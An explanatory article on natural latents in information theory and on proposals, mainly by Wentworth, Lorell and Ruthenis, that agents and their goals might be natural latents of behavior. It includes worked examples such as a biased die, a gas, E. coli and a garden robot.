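# Defining agents and their goals as natural latents of behavior

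## What a natural latent is

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a model of the world that accounts for everything two or more parts of the world have in common. An observer can work it out from any one of those parts alone. The temperature of a gas is the standard example. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the idea to identify which concepts different minds should end up sharing. Some researchers suspect that an agent's goals are natural latents.

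The underlying problem is an old one in the philosophy of science. W. V. O. Quine popularized the point that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions but share no internal structure. One forecaster might predict rain by thinking about pressure systems, and another by running a neural network full of unlabeled numbers. If their forecasts always agree, no observation will favor one over the other, and there is no obvious reason for the network to contain anything like "pressure".

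In practice, concepts converge a good deal anyway. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to babies and neural networks. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the candidate meanings before they heard it. Neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations, many of which people can understand. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about some part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when one of them can be certain, without looking inside the other's head, that the other's concepts contain hers.

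### Latents, bits and independence

Alice sees a long list of numbers between 1 and 6. She supposes they came from repeated rolls of a biased die, and she predicts the next number from her guess about the bias. The numbers are her observables, the variables she sees and wants to predict. The bias is a latent variable, or latent, which she never sees but uses to make sense of the numbers. Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network, and his latents are whatever the network computes internally.

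Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because its outcome is easy to predict. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If it is zero, Y is a function of X. Because H(Y | X) is an average, a value of 0.08 bits might mean slight uncertainty in every case, or one bit of uncertainty in one case out of twelve and none in the rest.

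Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help in guessing the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if knowing one does not help someone who already knows the third to guess the other. For example, a fogged mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature of the room, so each is a clue to the other. But for someone who has read the thermometer, the mirror gives no further help in guessing whether a person has goose pimples.

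### Mediation and redundancy

Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the observables and Λ for a latent. Mediation holds when the observables are independent of each other given Λ. For two observables that means

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Λ accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If the equation holds only approximately, the error is ε_med. With two observables, ε_med is the number of bits X₁ still provides about X₂ once Λ is known.

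Redundancy holds when each observable is enough, by itself, to work out Λ. In the exact case there are functions f₁ and f₂ with Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In the approximate case,

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with small patches of a picture of a bicycle. The bicycle's color is redundant over the patches because a viewer can determine it from any one patch.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant satisfies redundancy, since it can be computed from any observable. A copy of X₁ satisfies mediation, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. A natural latent must satisfy both conditions, which is hard because mediation requires Λ to contain everything the observables share, while redundancy rules out anything else.

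The temperature of an ideal gas at equilibrium in a fixed container satisfies both conditions to a good approximation. The observables here are the detailed molecular states of several chunks of the gas, some distance apart. A careful measurement of any one chunk gives the temperature, which is the same for all of them. Because molecular motion is chaotic, someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by inspecting those in another.

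The rolls of Alice's die are independent given its bias, so mediation is exact. But a single roll gives almost no evidence about the bias, so redundancy fails badly if every roll is its own observable. Redundancy holds much better if X₁ is the first hundred rolls and X₂ the next hundred, since either hundred gives a fair estimate of the bias.

The temperature and the bias in these examples have to be rounded, because both are continuous. Karakasis and Saad (2026) point out in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that the entropy of a continuous variable is infinite. If Λ were the bias to every decimal place, no finite batch of rolls would bring H(Λ | Xᵢ) down to a fraction of a bit, so "the bias" has to mean the bias to some sensible precision.

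### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables and a latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. The two latents may come from different people's models.

The exact case has a short proof. When Λ is fixed at one of its values, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so any function of X₁ is independent of any function of X₂. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Λ′. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So for each value of Λ there is just one possible value of Λ′.

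With approximation errors the result becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams whose errors add up. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the theorem in entropies, and an argument in that style makes it easier to see where the terms come from. Imagine somebody who knows Λ and wants to know Λ′. If she also saw X₁, she would have at most ε_red of doubt left. So her present doubt is at most ε_red plus whatever she would learn about Λ′ from X₁. How much could that be? Λ′ is nearly a function of X₂, so she can learn no more about Λ′ from X₁ than she learns about X₂ from it, give or take another ε_red. And she already knows Λ, so what she learns about X₂ from X₁ is at most ε_med.

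The paper gives a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and takes the median again. The bias is the mediator Λ, with no error, and the median of the first batch is Λ′. Carol can determine Λ′ exactly from the first batch. She can nearly always guess it from the second, and Wentworth and Lorell compute the remaining uncertainty as 0.058 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so for about 6 percent of possible coins, the second batch is little help in guessing which side came up more often in the first.

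Putting 0.058 into the bound gives 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Somebody who knows the coin's bias is therefore never more than 0.12 bits unsure, on average, about the median. (Since the first batch settles the median exactly, only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and more careful bookkeeping brings the bound down to 0.058.)

The median is not a natural latent, because it is redundant but mediates poorly. The paper gives no figure for this, but under the same assumptions the two batches share a little under 4 bits of information, and the median accounts for about 1 of them. Recording the bias in finer steps would account for more, but it would also add boundaries, and near each boundary the two batches might point to different steps.

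### Smallest, largest and unique

A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes the consequences for Alice's die and Bob's network, where X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of a hundred numbers.

Since Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it. Any variable that accounts for the overlap between X₁ and X₂ must therefore contain at least the information in Λ, which makes Λ the smallest mediator. Suppose a researcher finds some activations in Bob's network (numbers it computes internally) that mediate between the two batches. Alice then knows that those activations encode the bias of her die, though they may encode many other things as well.

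Because Λ mediates, it determines every redundant variable, so it is the most informative of them. If the researcher finds activations that she can estimate accurately from either batch alone, the bias determines their values. Those activations may contain less information than the bias, such as only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up.

If the activations satisfy both conditions, each variable determines the other. The two are then the same variable up to relabeling, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains about one variable given the other is at most the sum in the theorem.

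### Translation between two observers

The original question can now have a precise answer. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions about Alice and Bob:

- They agree on the observables, meaning that P(X₁, X₂) is the same in both of their models. They can disagree about anything else in the world.
- They divide what they observe into the same parts, X₁ and X₂.
- Each one's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that person's own model.

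Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The first half is already proved, because Bob's latent is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. For the other half, suppose Alice has her guarantee. X₁ by itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, so Bob could use X₁ as his latent and satisfy all the assumptions. The guarantee covers this case, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and it satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

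The guarantee is meant to hold for every possible Bob, including this one, even though nobody's concept of the weather is a complete transcript of Monday. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the conditions are necessary only in the absence of further constraints. If Alice had reason to think that Bob's concepts were compact, some of her other latents might carry over too. So a concept that fails the conditions may still match one of Bob's, but Alice can't count on it from these assumptions alone.

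In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, readers pointed out that Alice's latent must be assumed to mediate, because otherwise she could offer a constant, which is trivially a function of anything Bob has. They also noted that the independence only has to hold within each observer's model and need not be a fact about the world.

The assumption that their predictions agree is stronger than it looks, because small disagreements can sometimes break the result. The theorem also guarantees only that some function takes Bob's latent to Alice's. She may not know which function, or where in a large network to look for the latent. A translation in the other direction is guaranteed only if Bob's latent is natural too.

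### When a natural latent exists

Two observables often have no exact natural latent. Exact redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given this shared value. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if some such value accounts for all the dependence between the observables. Slow change can produce this, at least approximately. If a system thoroughly scrambles everything over time except one conserved quantity, its state now and its state much later share that quantity and are otherwise independent.

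*Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* describes the exact case using a table of joint probabilities that has a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. If a natural latent exists, one can reorder the rows and columns so that the table splits into separate blocks with zeros everywhere else, and within each block the row and column are independent. The latent is the label of the block. If X₁ and X₂ are independent, there is only one block, and the natural latent is a trivial constant.

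Both conditions predate the term "natural latent". In 1973 Gács and Körner looked for the highest-entropy variable that can be computed from each of two observables separately, and in 1975 Wyner looked for the least informative variable that makes the observables independent. Karakasis and Saad explain that the mutual information of the observables, which is the number of bits that either reveals about the other, always lies between the entropy of the Gács–Körner variable and the information that Wyner's variable carries about the observables. All three quantities are equal exactly when the Gács–Körner variable makes the observables independent, which is the condition for an exact natural latent to exist.

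Let A, B and C be three independent fair bits. If X₁ is the pair (A, B) and X₂ is the pair (A, C), then A is an exact natural latent. Now suppose instead that X₁ is one fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10 percent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so no variable except a constant can be determined with certainty from each bit alone, and the Gács–Körner quantity is zero. The mutual information is about 0.53 bits and Wyner's quantity is about 0.87 bits. The two bits are correlated, but they have no exact natural latent. Most real data resemble the noisy copy more than the first example, so the interesting natural latents are nearly always approximate.

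An older definition, which Wentworth and Lorell call a stochastic natural latent, is weaker. Λ need not be something you can work out from X₁, as long as someone who has seen X₁ would learn almost nothing more about Λ from X₂, and vice versa. A reader suggested the mirror and the goose pimples as an example. If the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give people goose pimples, you learn as much about the temperature from one as from both, although neither is enough to work it out. In that case, a cruder variable, whether the room is in that temperature range, meets the stricter definition. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gave a computer-checked proof that with two observables, some variable always meets the stricter definition with a total error at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, has since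 come down to 96, and cannot go below about 1.95. The guarantee is still weak at 96, since a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits ensures only that a strict one exists with a total error of at most about 1 bit.

### More than two observables, and chunking

Three or more observables may have no natural latent even when every pair of them has one. Let U, V and T be independent bits, and let X₁ = (U, V), X₂ = (V, T) and X₃ = (T, U). The bit shared by each pair is a natural latent for that pair, but the three together have none, because no bit appears in all of them. The triple (U, V, T) mediates between the three observables, and one can recover it from any two of them, though not from any one. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* uses this weaker kind of redundancy, where all the observables but one are enough to recover the latent. Sam Eisenstat's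 theory of condensation handles such cases more directly, by allowing a separate latent for every subset of the observables. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural* derives the uniqueness of natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's results.

Often the easiest fix is to choose bigger observables. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell note that any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but that their proven error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Grouping observables into chunks like this can never increase either error. A chunk includes everything in its parts, so an observer can work out Λ at least as well from the chunk as from any one part. Mediation also has to account only for dependence between chunks, rather than between all the parts.

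The drawback of grouping observables into chunks is that the latent no longer has to account for anything that happens inside a chunk. If each roll of the die depended a little on the roll just before it, the two halves of the sequence would be almost independent given the long-run frequencies of the faces, and the natural latent over the halves could leave out that dependence. If everything were in one chunk, there would be no second observable and the theorem's guarantee would disappear. Somebody has to choose how to divide the observables into parts, because the mathematics takes that division as given.

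## Who has proposed that agents and goals are natural latents, and what they claimed

For a gas, dividing up the observables is easy, because almost any set of well-separated chunks gives the same temperature. An agent is harder. Somebody who hopes to find a person's goal in her behavior has to decide what counts as the person, which stretches of behavior to compare, and whether "goal" is a sensible thing to look for at all. People who write about this often run four different claims together:

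- "Agent" is a natural category. People, bacteria and markets have something in common, and very different observers would all end up with a concept for it.
- The boundaries of particular agents are natural. Different observers would agree about which parts of the world make up one agent and which are its surroundings.
- A system's goal is a natural latent of its behavior. The goal accounts for what different stretches of the behavior share, and an observer can work it out from any one of them.
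- The things that goals are about are natural latents. If a woman wants her tree to stay healthy, "tree" is a concept that other minds would share with her.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. "Wave" is a useful category even though nobody can say exactly where one wave ends and the next begins, and "agent" might be like that. A clerk might spend every working day searching for banknotes whose serial numbers add up to 37. You could infer his goal from any day's work, but few other minds would have a concept for those banknotes. And someone who wants a different thing each morning might only ever want ordinary things, like trees and cars.

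Wentworth and Lorell first published a formal definition of natural latents at the end of 2023. Earlier proposals used the looser idea of a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different minds would converge on because of how the world is structured.

### Bacteria and markets

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and economics. In Filan's interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he says that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping track of its surroundings and making decisions. Their mathematical models, however, contain only systems of equations for the cell's chemistry, with a few feedback loops.

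If someone drops a sugar cube into a dish of *E. coli*, the bacteria gather around it. At that scale any single measurement of the sugar is very noisy, so each bacterium in effect compares its readings over time. While the concentration is rising, it keeps swimming. When the concentration falls, it tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. "It is trying to reach the sugar" summarizes this behavior well, and would still do so if different molecules produced the same behavior. Wentworth wanted a method for recovering the goal from the equations.

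Wentworth had more trouble with markets. Results called coherence theorems imply, roughly, that if nobody can reliably take money from a trader, the trader must be acting as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. Financial markets are extremely hard to take money from, so a market should have a utility function. While looking for it, Wentworth came across an existing result in economics that even an ideal market generally has none. Suppose the traders in a market start with 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares between them, and end up with 150 of each. The rate at which they will now swap one for the other depends on which traders became richer in the process. If it was those who prefer Apple, Apple will be expensive. A utility function over shareholdings would give the same rate however the traders reached 150 of each.

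Wentworth took this as a sign that the usual definition of an agent was too narrow, and he proposed treating markets as committees of agents. His proposal, made several years before the formal definition of natural latents, assumes that "agent" is a natural category. *Agent foundations* makes a similar assumption. It describes agents as a real phenomenon that does not depend on what they are made of, but acknowledges that researchers have not settled which mathematical object the phenomenon is.

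The category of agents could be too broad to be useful. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some authors count thermostats as agents. One skeptic has conjectured that a bubble of vapor "maximizing its volume" in boiling water does not differ in kind from a bacterium swimming toward food. Every sequence of actions fits some utility function, so a good fit is not enough to tell the bubble from the bacterium.

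Filan doubted that anyone needs a theory of abstraction to define agents. He pointed out that "agent" is also a word, yet people can understand agents without much philosophy of language. Wentworth granted that physicists had defined force and mass without a theory of abstraction, and that agency might be just as clean a concept, but he expected such a theory to help researchers define it much faster. He classed agency and information as mathematical abstractions, unlike physical ones such as "water bottle", but later in the same interview he said that his framework, which relies on probabilities, handles mathematical abstractions very badly. *The Plan* (2023), his yearly account of his research strategy, still lists abstraction without uncertainty as the biggest thing missing from natural latents. If "agent" is a mathematical abstraction like "group" or "field" in algebra, then by Wentworth's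 account the definition of a natural latent does not yet apply to it. The claims about particular agents and their goals avoid this difficulty, since an observer can be uncertain about what a particular bacterium or person wants.

Wentworth also told Filan that an agent's boundary is an abstraction. The laws of physics don't specify a boundary between a bacterium and its environment, so it must come from somewhere else. This suggests that boundaries depend on abstraction, but observers might still draw them in different places. Filan's example of a bad abstraction was an object made of a piece of Jupiter, a piece of Mars and a piece of Wentworth's hat. Nobody would propose that object as an agent, but combinations that work rather well as abstractions are harder to judge.

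### The human and the phone

A critic, apparently the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, had raised such a case in 2019, when Wentworth first proposed studying bacteria, markets and other real systems to learn what agents have in common. The critic cited Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. He argued that there is no such thing as *the* wants of *E. coli*. In his view, people ascribe wants to it because that is a convenient way to think about a complicated world, and several different ascriptions may be about equally convenient.

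*Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that Dennett's original account is subtler than the popular summaries. Dennett thought that the patterns people find with the intentional stance are really there in the behavior, but also that two people might find different patterns in the same behavior, with no further fact to settle who was right.

The critic added that prediction cannot be the only standard for a good model, because knowing what a man wants barely helps predict the exact words of his next email. And if the standard is how well a model predicts for its size, too many models pass. Even the "right" model of a human would also work surprisingly well for a human plus a phone, or for systems slightly smaller or larger than a human. The critic thought it would be wrong to solve this by choosing whichever model does best.

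Wentworth replied that a good abstraction also has to have the right structure. His example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how air and water flow using averages, such as density and momentum, in each small region rather than individual molecules. The averages in one region can be predicted from those in neighboring regions and some general properties of the fluid. Wentworth called this closure. If you also track how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is, you may need further statistics to predict it, and then others to predict those. If you drop the density in a few regions, your predictions go wrong everywhere else. A description with slightly more or slightly less information than Navier–Stokes is therefore much worse. Wentworth expected that people, too, would have one natural level of description, at which they are agents with wants, and that few nearby descriptions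 would work as well.

This answers part of the objection. If a description only has to trade size against accuracy, there is a smooth range of options and no reason to choose any one of them. Requiring closure rules out some of these options. In a turbulent flow, for example, averages over larger regions can no longer be predicted from their current values alone, so engineers have to add extra assumptions.

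Even for fluids, though, more than one description is closed. A complete list of the molecules' positions and velocities is also closed, and so is the Boltzmann equation, which tracks the distribution of molecular velocities at each place and still works in gases too thin for Navier–Stokes. These descriptions are very different from each other, which fits Wentworth's claim that there are few *nearby* rivals, but closure alone doesn't determine which one to use.

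It is less clear that closure helps with the phone. Suppose Maya keeps all her appointments in her phone. An observer needs the calendar to predict where she will be on Thursday afternoon. If his model covers only Maya, her reminders come from outside it. A model of Maya plus her phone is more self-contained, so closure seems to favor the critic's larger system. Wentworth did not return to the phone in his reply.

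The example is a problem for the claim that boundaries are natural, but less of a problem for the claim about goals. Say Maya is trying to get her sister elected mayor. An observer who tracks Maya and another who tracks Maya plus her phone can both find the campaign in what she does each day, although they disagree about where the agent ends. The theorem about translation does not cover these two observers, because it assumes that they divide what they observe into the same parts. Adding the phone also changes the natural latent. The phone holds the same contact list on Monday and Tuesday, so a latent that accounts for everything the two days share has to include that list as well as the campaign.

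Closure resembles only one of the two conditions for a natural latent. It is similar to mediation, because someone who has the averages can ignore the molecular detail, but it has no counterpart to redundancy, and the uniqueness results need both. Wentworth was describing what he expected to find, and he did not have a definition to test until four years later.

### What happened with *E. coli*

Wentworth's second answer, in 2019, was that there is an unambiguous sense in which some systems implement a particular probabilistic model and others do not, even when the match is only approximate. *The Plan* reports a test of this idea on *E. coli*. Wentworth took a set of equations that researchers had fitted to the bacterium's movement toward food and looked in them for a naive Bayes model, which has one hidden variable and several clues that are independent of each other once the hidden variable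 is known. The equations for finding a match were linear and therefore easy to solve, but the solution was extremely unstable because the conditions for a match left far too much undetermined.

The critic had predicted this kind of trouble, but Wentworth concluded from it that when people see something as an agent, they rely on additional constraints that he had left out. One possible constraint is that the variables in an agent's model of the world should correspond to real things around it. He also suggested that only certain structures in the world count as "things", and that agents are presumably a subset of those. This second suggestion repeats the claim about boundaries. He hopes it will fix the method, but there is no independent evidence for it yet.

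Others have taken up the critic's alternative. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* gives a mathematical treatment inspired by Dennett, though it does not claim to capture everything he had in mind. It describes a system from the physical stance as a machine with internal states, and from the intentional stance by relating the system's inputs and outputs to what it calls a teleo-environment, roughly an environment with a standard of success.

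By 2023 the two sides had moved closer. *The Plan* approaches the problem of defining self-copying systems through the question of which structures a wide variety of minds would model as making copies of themselves. This question, much like the critic's, is about how observers see the world, but Wentworth expects the observers to agree, whereas the critic expected several good answers.

### Values, and the things people value

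Wentworth is most confident about what goals refer to. He told Filan that people care about trees and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields. He also argued more generally that noise wipes out most of the detail about any small part of the world before it reaches anything far away, leaving only a few summaries. An agent that wants to affect distant things can only do so through those summaries. In a large world most things are distant, so most goals should be about natural abstractions. In 2022 he had only recently begun to think about agents in this way, and he said that his mathematics did not yet cover them explicitly.

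He has been less sure about the goals themselves. In an online comment at the end of 2021, he gave at least an 85 percent chance that the inputs to human values (the things humans care about) are natural abstractions. He was less certain that the values are, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The person he was talking to pointed out that such disagreement can also be evidence for shared concepts. People argue about how much liberty matters and what to give up for it, which would be hard to do without roughly agreeing on what liberty is.

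Cultural differences are evidence against a single set of values shared by all humans, but not against the claim that one person's goal is a natural latent of her own behavior. For example, two rivals for the same office have incompatible goals, but each goal might still be easy to work out from any week of that candidate's campaign.

In December 2022, Steiner returned to the problem of rival abstractions, arguing that there are too many natural abstractions close to human values. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others. An abstraction is more natural if more of the efficient ways to learn about the world favor it, and if it is easier to locate in what is learned. The post defines "ideal values" as the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its guess is that the most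 natural abstraction nearby is "the minimal latents of ideal values". A minimal latent is the smallest mediator. Wentworth was working on this idea at the time, and it led to natural latents.

Of the proposals made before the formal definition, this post comes nearest to calling a goal a natural latent. But its author explained in the comments that the minimal latent captures what various models of human values have in common, so it is not a latent of anybody's behavior. The author wrote that they were not confident in the proposal, and readers objected to it. One pointed out that if the values people want an AI to pursue are not the natural abstraction, Steiner's problem remains. Another asked what the minimal model would be good for, and the author answered that an AI could safely optimize for it.

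It is hard to see why that would be safe. Suppose two models of human values both count pain as bad but differ on privacy. Their overlap includes only the part about pain, so a system that pursued only the overlap would have no reason to protect privacy. The variable that best summarizes an overlap may leave out things that matter a great deal to everyone concerned.

### Ruthenis's causal mirror

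Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, has made the most ambitious claim about abstraction and agents. At about the time the formal definition appeared, Ruthenis described an ideal agent as a "causal mirror". When such an agent reads a newspaper article, it infers from the light reaching its eyes that there is a page, from the page that somebody wrote an article, and from the article that certain events took place. When it plans, it starts with the outcome it wants and works back through the causes of that outcome to its own actions. In both cases the agent reasons from effects to causes, reflecting the past through its observations and the future through its actions.

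Ruthenis supports the comparison with some mathematics. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes x, with utilities u(x). Let Q be the probability distribution that gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^u(x), and let P be the distribution of outcomes that the agent's actions would produce. The cross-entropy between them is

−Σ P(x) log Q(x),

which equals a constant minus the expected utility. To maximize expected utility is therefore to minimize cross-entropy, a quantity that is also common in statistics and machine learning.

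But planning and inference use cross-entropy differently. Someone learning from data cannot change P, so she adjusts Q, and does best by matching P exactly. A planner adjusts P, and does best by always producing the most likely outcome under Q. Suppose Q gives tea a probability of 75 percent and coffee 25 percent. An agent that always serves tea gets a cross-entropy of about 0.42 bits, which is better than the 0.81 or so it would get by serving coffee a quarter of the time to match Q.

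A perfect causal mirror would have to model the whole universe, including itself and any other agents that were modeling it. Real agents have to approximate, and Ruthenis looks to research on natural abstraction for a theory of which approximations work. If the picture is roughly right, such a theory would fill the last major gap in the theory of agents. The remaining work might be difficult, but it would be technical, and a large team of mathematicians and engineers could divide it up. Ruthenis was unsure whether the mirror was a real insight or a "fake framework", and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025 and a robust solution to AI alignment by about 2030. One commenter objected that the picture builds the direction of time into the definition of an agent, when that direction might be only a fact about physics.

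Of the four claims, Ruthenis relies most on "agent" being a natural category. The picture takes the agent's boundary and goal as given and does not explain how an observer would find either, so it does not directly support the idea that a goal is a natural latent of behavior.

### Where the research plan stands

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposed to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside an AI reliably, then find one that would make a good goal and make it the target of the AI's planning. He hoped for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures inside a trained or evolved system tend to match natural abstractions in its environment. He called natural latents the clearest progress of 2023, because they apply to finite systems, tolerate approximation, and require only a probability distribution to start from.

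Two years later, *The Plan* (2025) reports that he and Lorell had spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents and then shifted their main focus. It calls natural latents a major foothold, and arguably the only rigorous one so far, but says that they do not know what the next one will look like. To find it, they are studying physical systems, as with the gas, and asking what makes a particular summary suit them. They are also looking inside neural networks for general rules about how the networks come to represent patterns in the data.

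The problems it lists are general, and none is about defining an agent or a goal. One that still matters a good deal for goals is that natural latents may reveal which variables belong in a high-level law, but they reveal little about the law itself. For an agent, that law would have to describe how a goal turns into action.

Readers of the update doubted that goals would fit the plan. One suggested that concepts such as love and humor depend on how human minds are built and may not be natural for an AI. Another argued that values are spread messily through a mind, in drives and habits that each make sense only alongside the rest, so nobody could install a new goal with a small edit. He asked what it would take to make someone alone on a desert island work on a single algebra problem for 50 years, since she would eventually ask herself why she was doing it. A third reader replied that people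 can easily plan for goals they don't have, almost as well as for their own, so at least the planning part of a mind must be easy to redirect.

The objection about messy values mainly concerns changing a goal from the inside. A natural latent of behavior does not need its own location, just as temperature is not stored at one spot in a gas. But if different situations trigger different drives, a person's behavior at work and at home may have little in common, and there may be no substantial goal for an observer to find in both.

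The 2026 results described earlier, Lorell's computer-checked bound and Karakasis and Saad's comparison with older information theory, are about latents in general. There still appears to be no published theorem that defines an agent or a goal as a natural latent, so anyone who wants one has to work it out from the general definition.

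## A goal as the variable behind one system's behavior

Each morning, a garden robot carries enough water for only one bed of plants. Its owner has set it to look after either the roses or the tomatoes, and a neighbor who can see the garden thinks the two are equally likely. The robot waters the bed its owner chose on 95 percent of mornings, and on the rest a faulty sensor sends it to the other bed. Is the robot's goal a natural latent of what the neighbor sees?

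Nobody appears to have published a definition for goals that would settle this. The one below is reconstructed from Wentworth and Lorell's general definition, and the robot calculations are worked out from it, not taken from their paper.

### The definition

Let C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₙ be contexts, let Xᵢ be the system's behavior in context Cᵢ, and let G be its goal. The observer knows the contexts but not the goal. G is a natural latent of the system's behavior if two things are true:

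- **Mediation.** Given G, behavior in one context says nothing about behavior in another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | G) = P(X₁ | G) · … · P(Xₙ | G), exactly or to within a few hundredths of a bit.
- **Redundancy.** Behavior in each context is enough to work out the goal: H(G | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

All of these probabilities take the contexts as given. Otherwise the weather could break mediation. If rain tends to last for days and the robot stays in its shed when it rains, one morning in the shed makes another more likely, whatever the robot's goal. A neighbor who already knows which mornings were wet learns nothing about the other mornings from seeing the robot stay in on a rainy one. The contexts also must not reveal the goal by themselves. By August, healthy roses next to a row of dead tomatoes would reveal it before the robot left its shed. The simplest assumption is that somebody fixed the contexts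 in advance.

The robot's policy is the rule that maps each context to an action, including the random effect of the sensor. If the robot has no memory, its policy satisfies mediation, because someone who knows the policy and the contexts can't improve her guess about the robot's actions on Thursday by looking at its actions on Monday. By the central theorem, anything redundant must then be a function of the policy. Calling the goal a natural latent therefore means that every stretch of behavior reveals this part of the policy, and that no other part affects more than one stretch.

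### Ten mornings

The neighbor watches for one morning and sees the robot water the roses. She is now 95 percent sure that the roses are its goal. Her remaining uncertainty is

h(0.05) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Mediation is exact, since the sensor fails independently from one morning to the next. But the goal has an entropy of only one bit, so 0.29 bits is a large redundancy error. Two single mornings are much like the bit and its noisy copy described earlier. They show the same bed 90.5 percent of the time, and they share about 0.55 bits.

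Now suppose each observable is a chunk of ten mornings. Each visit to the roses multiplies the odds in favor of the roses by 19, and each visit to the tomatoes divides them by 19, so seven visits to the roses and three to the tomatoes give odds of 19⁴ to 1, or about 130,000 to 1. Only an even split leaves the neighbor's odds unchanged, and that happens about six times in 100,000. On average, ten mornings leave about 0.0001 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and roughly two-thirds of that comes from the even splits.

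The goal is therefore almost exactly a natural latent between one chunk of ten mornings and the next. Suppose someone else uses a neural network to predict the robot's mornings, makes the same predictions as the neighbor, and has never thought of the robot as wanting anything. If the numbers inside the network mediate between the two chunks, they determine the goal to within about 0.0002 bits.

The more goals a system might have, the longer each chunk of its behavior must be to reveal which one it has. A goal drawn from a thousand equally likely ones has an entropy of about 10 bits. Each morning's choice between two beds gives at most one bit, so a chunk must cover at least ten mornings to reveal the goal, even with a perfect sensor.

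### Adding a habit

The robot has to go around a pond on its way to the beds. Each robot of this make has a lasting tendency, set at the factory, to go either clockwise or counterclockwise. The two tendencies are equally common and independent of the goal, and the robot follows its own on 95 percent of mornings. The neighbor can see the robot's route as clearly as the bed it goes to.

Suppose the owner now tells her the goal. The first ten mornings still help her predict the next ten, because they show which way around the pond the robot usually goes. Given the goal, the two chunks still share more than 0.999 bits of information, so the goal alone fails the mediation condition by almost a whole bit. The natural latent is the pair of goal and habit, because the chunks are independent given both, and ten mornings leave only about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty about the pair.

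The goal is still redundant, so a neural network that accounts for both beds and routes must contain it somewhere, but nothing in the definition singles it out. The pair is only a label with four values. One person might describe it by the bed and the route, and another by the bed and whether the robot is "regular", meaning that it either prefers roses and goes clockwise or prefers tomatoes and goes counterclockwise. Regularity is a strange property, but it shows in any ten mornings as clearly as the goal does.

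Computing the latent directly doesn't help with this. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to find a natural latent without guessing it first, by redrawing every observable once, each conditional on the others. Here that means drawing a new first ten mornings based on the second ten, and a new second ten based on the first. The new mornings keep the usual bed and route but put the mistakes on different days. They therefore contain the pair, and no step in the procedure separates out a goal.

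If the neighbor ignores the route and records only which bed the robot waters, the goal is a natural latent again. But she has to know beforehand that the route has nothing to do with the goal. For all she can see, the owner might want a path worn into the grass on one side of the pond.

Some lasting traits take longer to detect. In a version of the example without the pond, the neighbor doesn't know how good the sensor is. She thinks it equally likely that the robot finds the right bed 95 percent or 80 percent of the time. Given the goal, two chunks of ten mornings share about 0.11 bits, because several mistakes in one chunk suggest a bad sensor and so more mistakes in the other. But after ten mornings she still has about 0.68 bits of uncertainty about the sensor, so adding its quality to the latent would ruin redundancy. The goal alone is a fair approximation, with errors of 0.11 bits for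 mediation and about 0.03 for redundancy.

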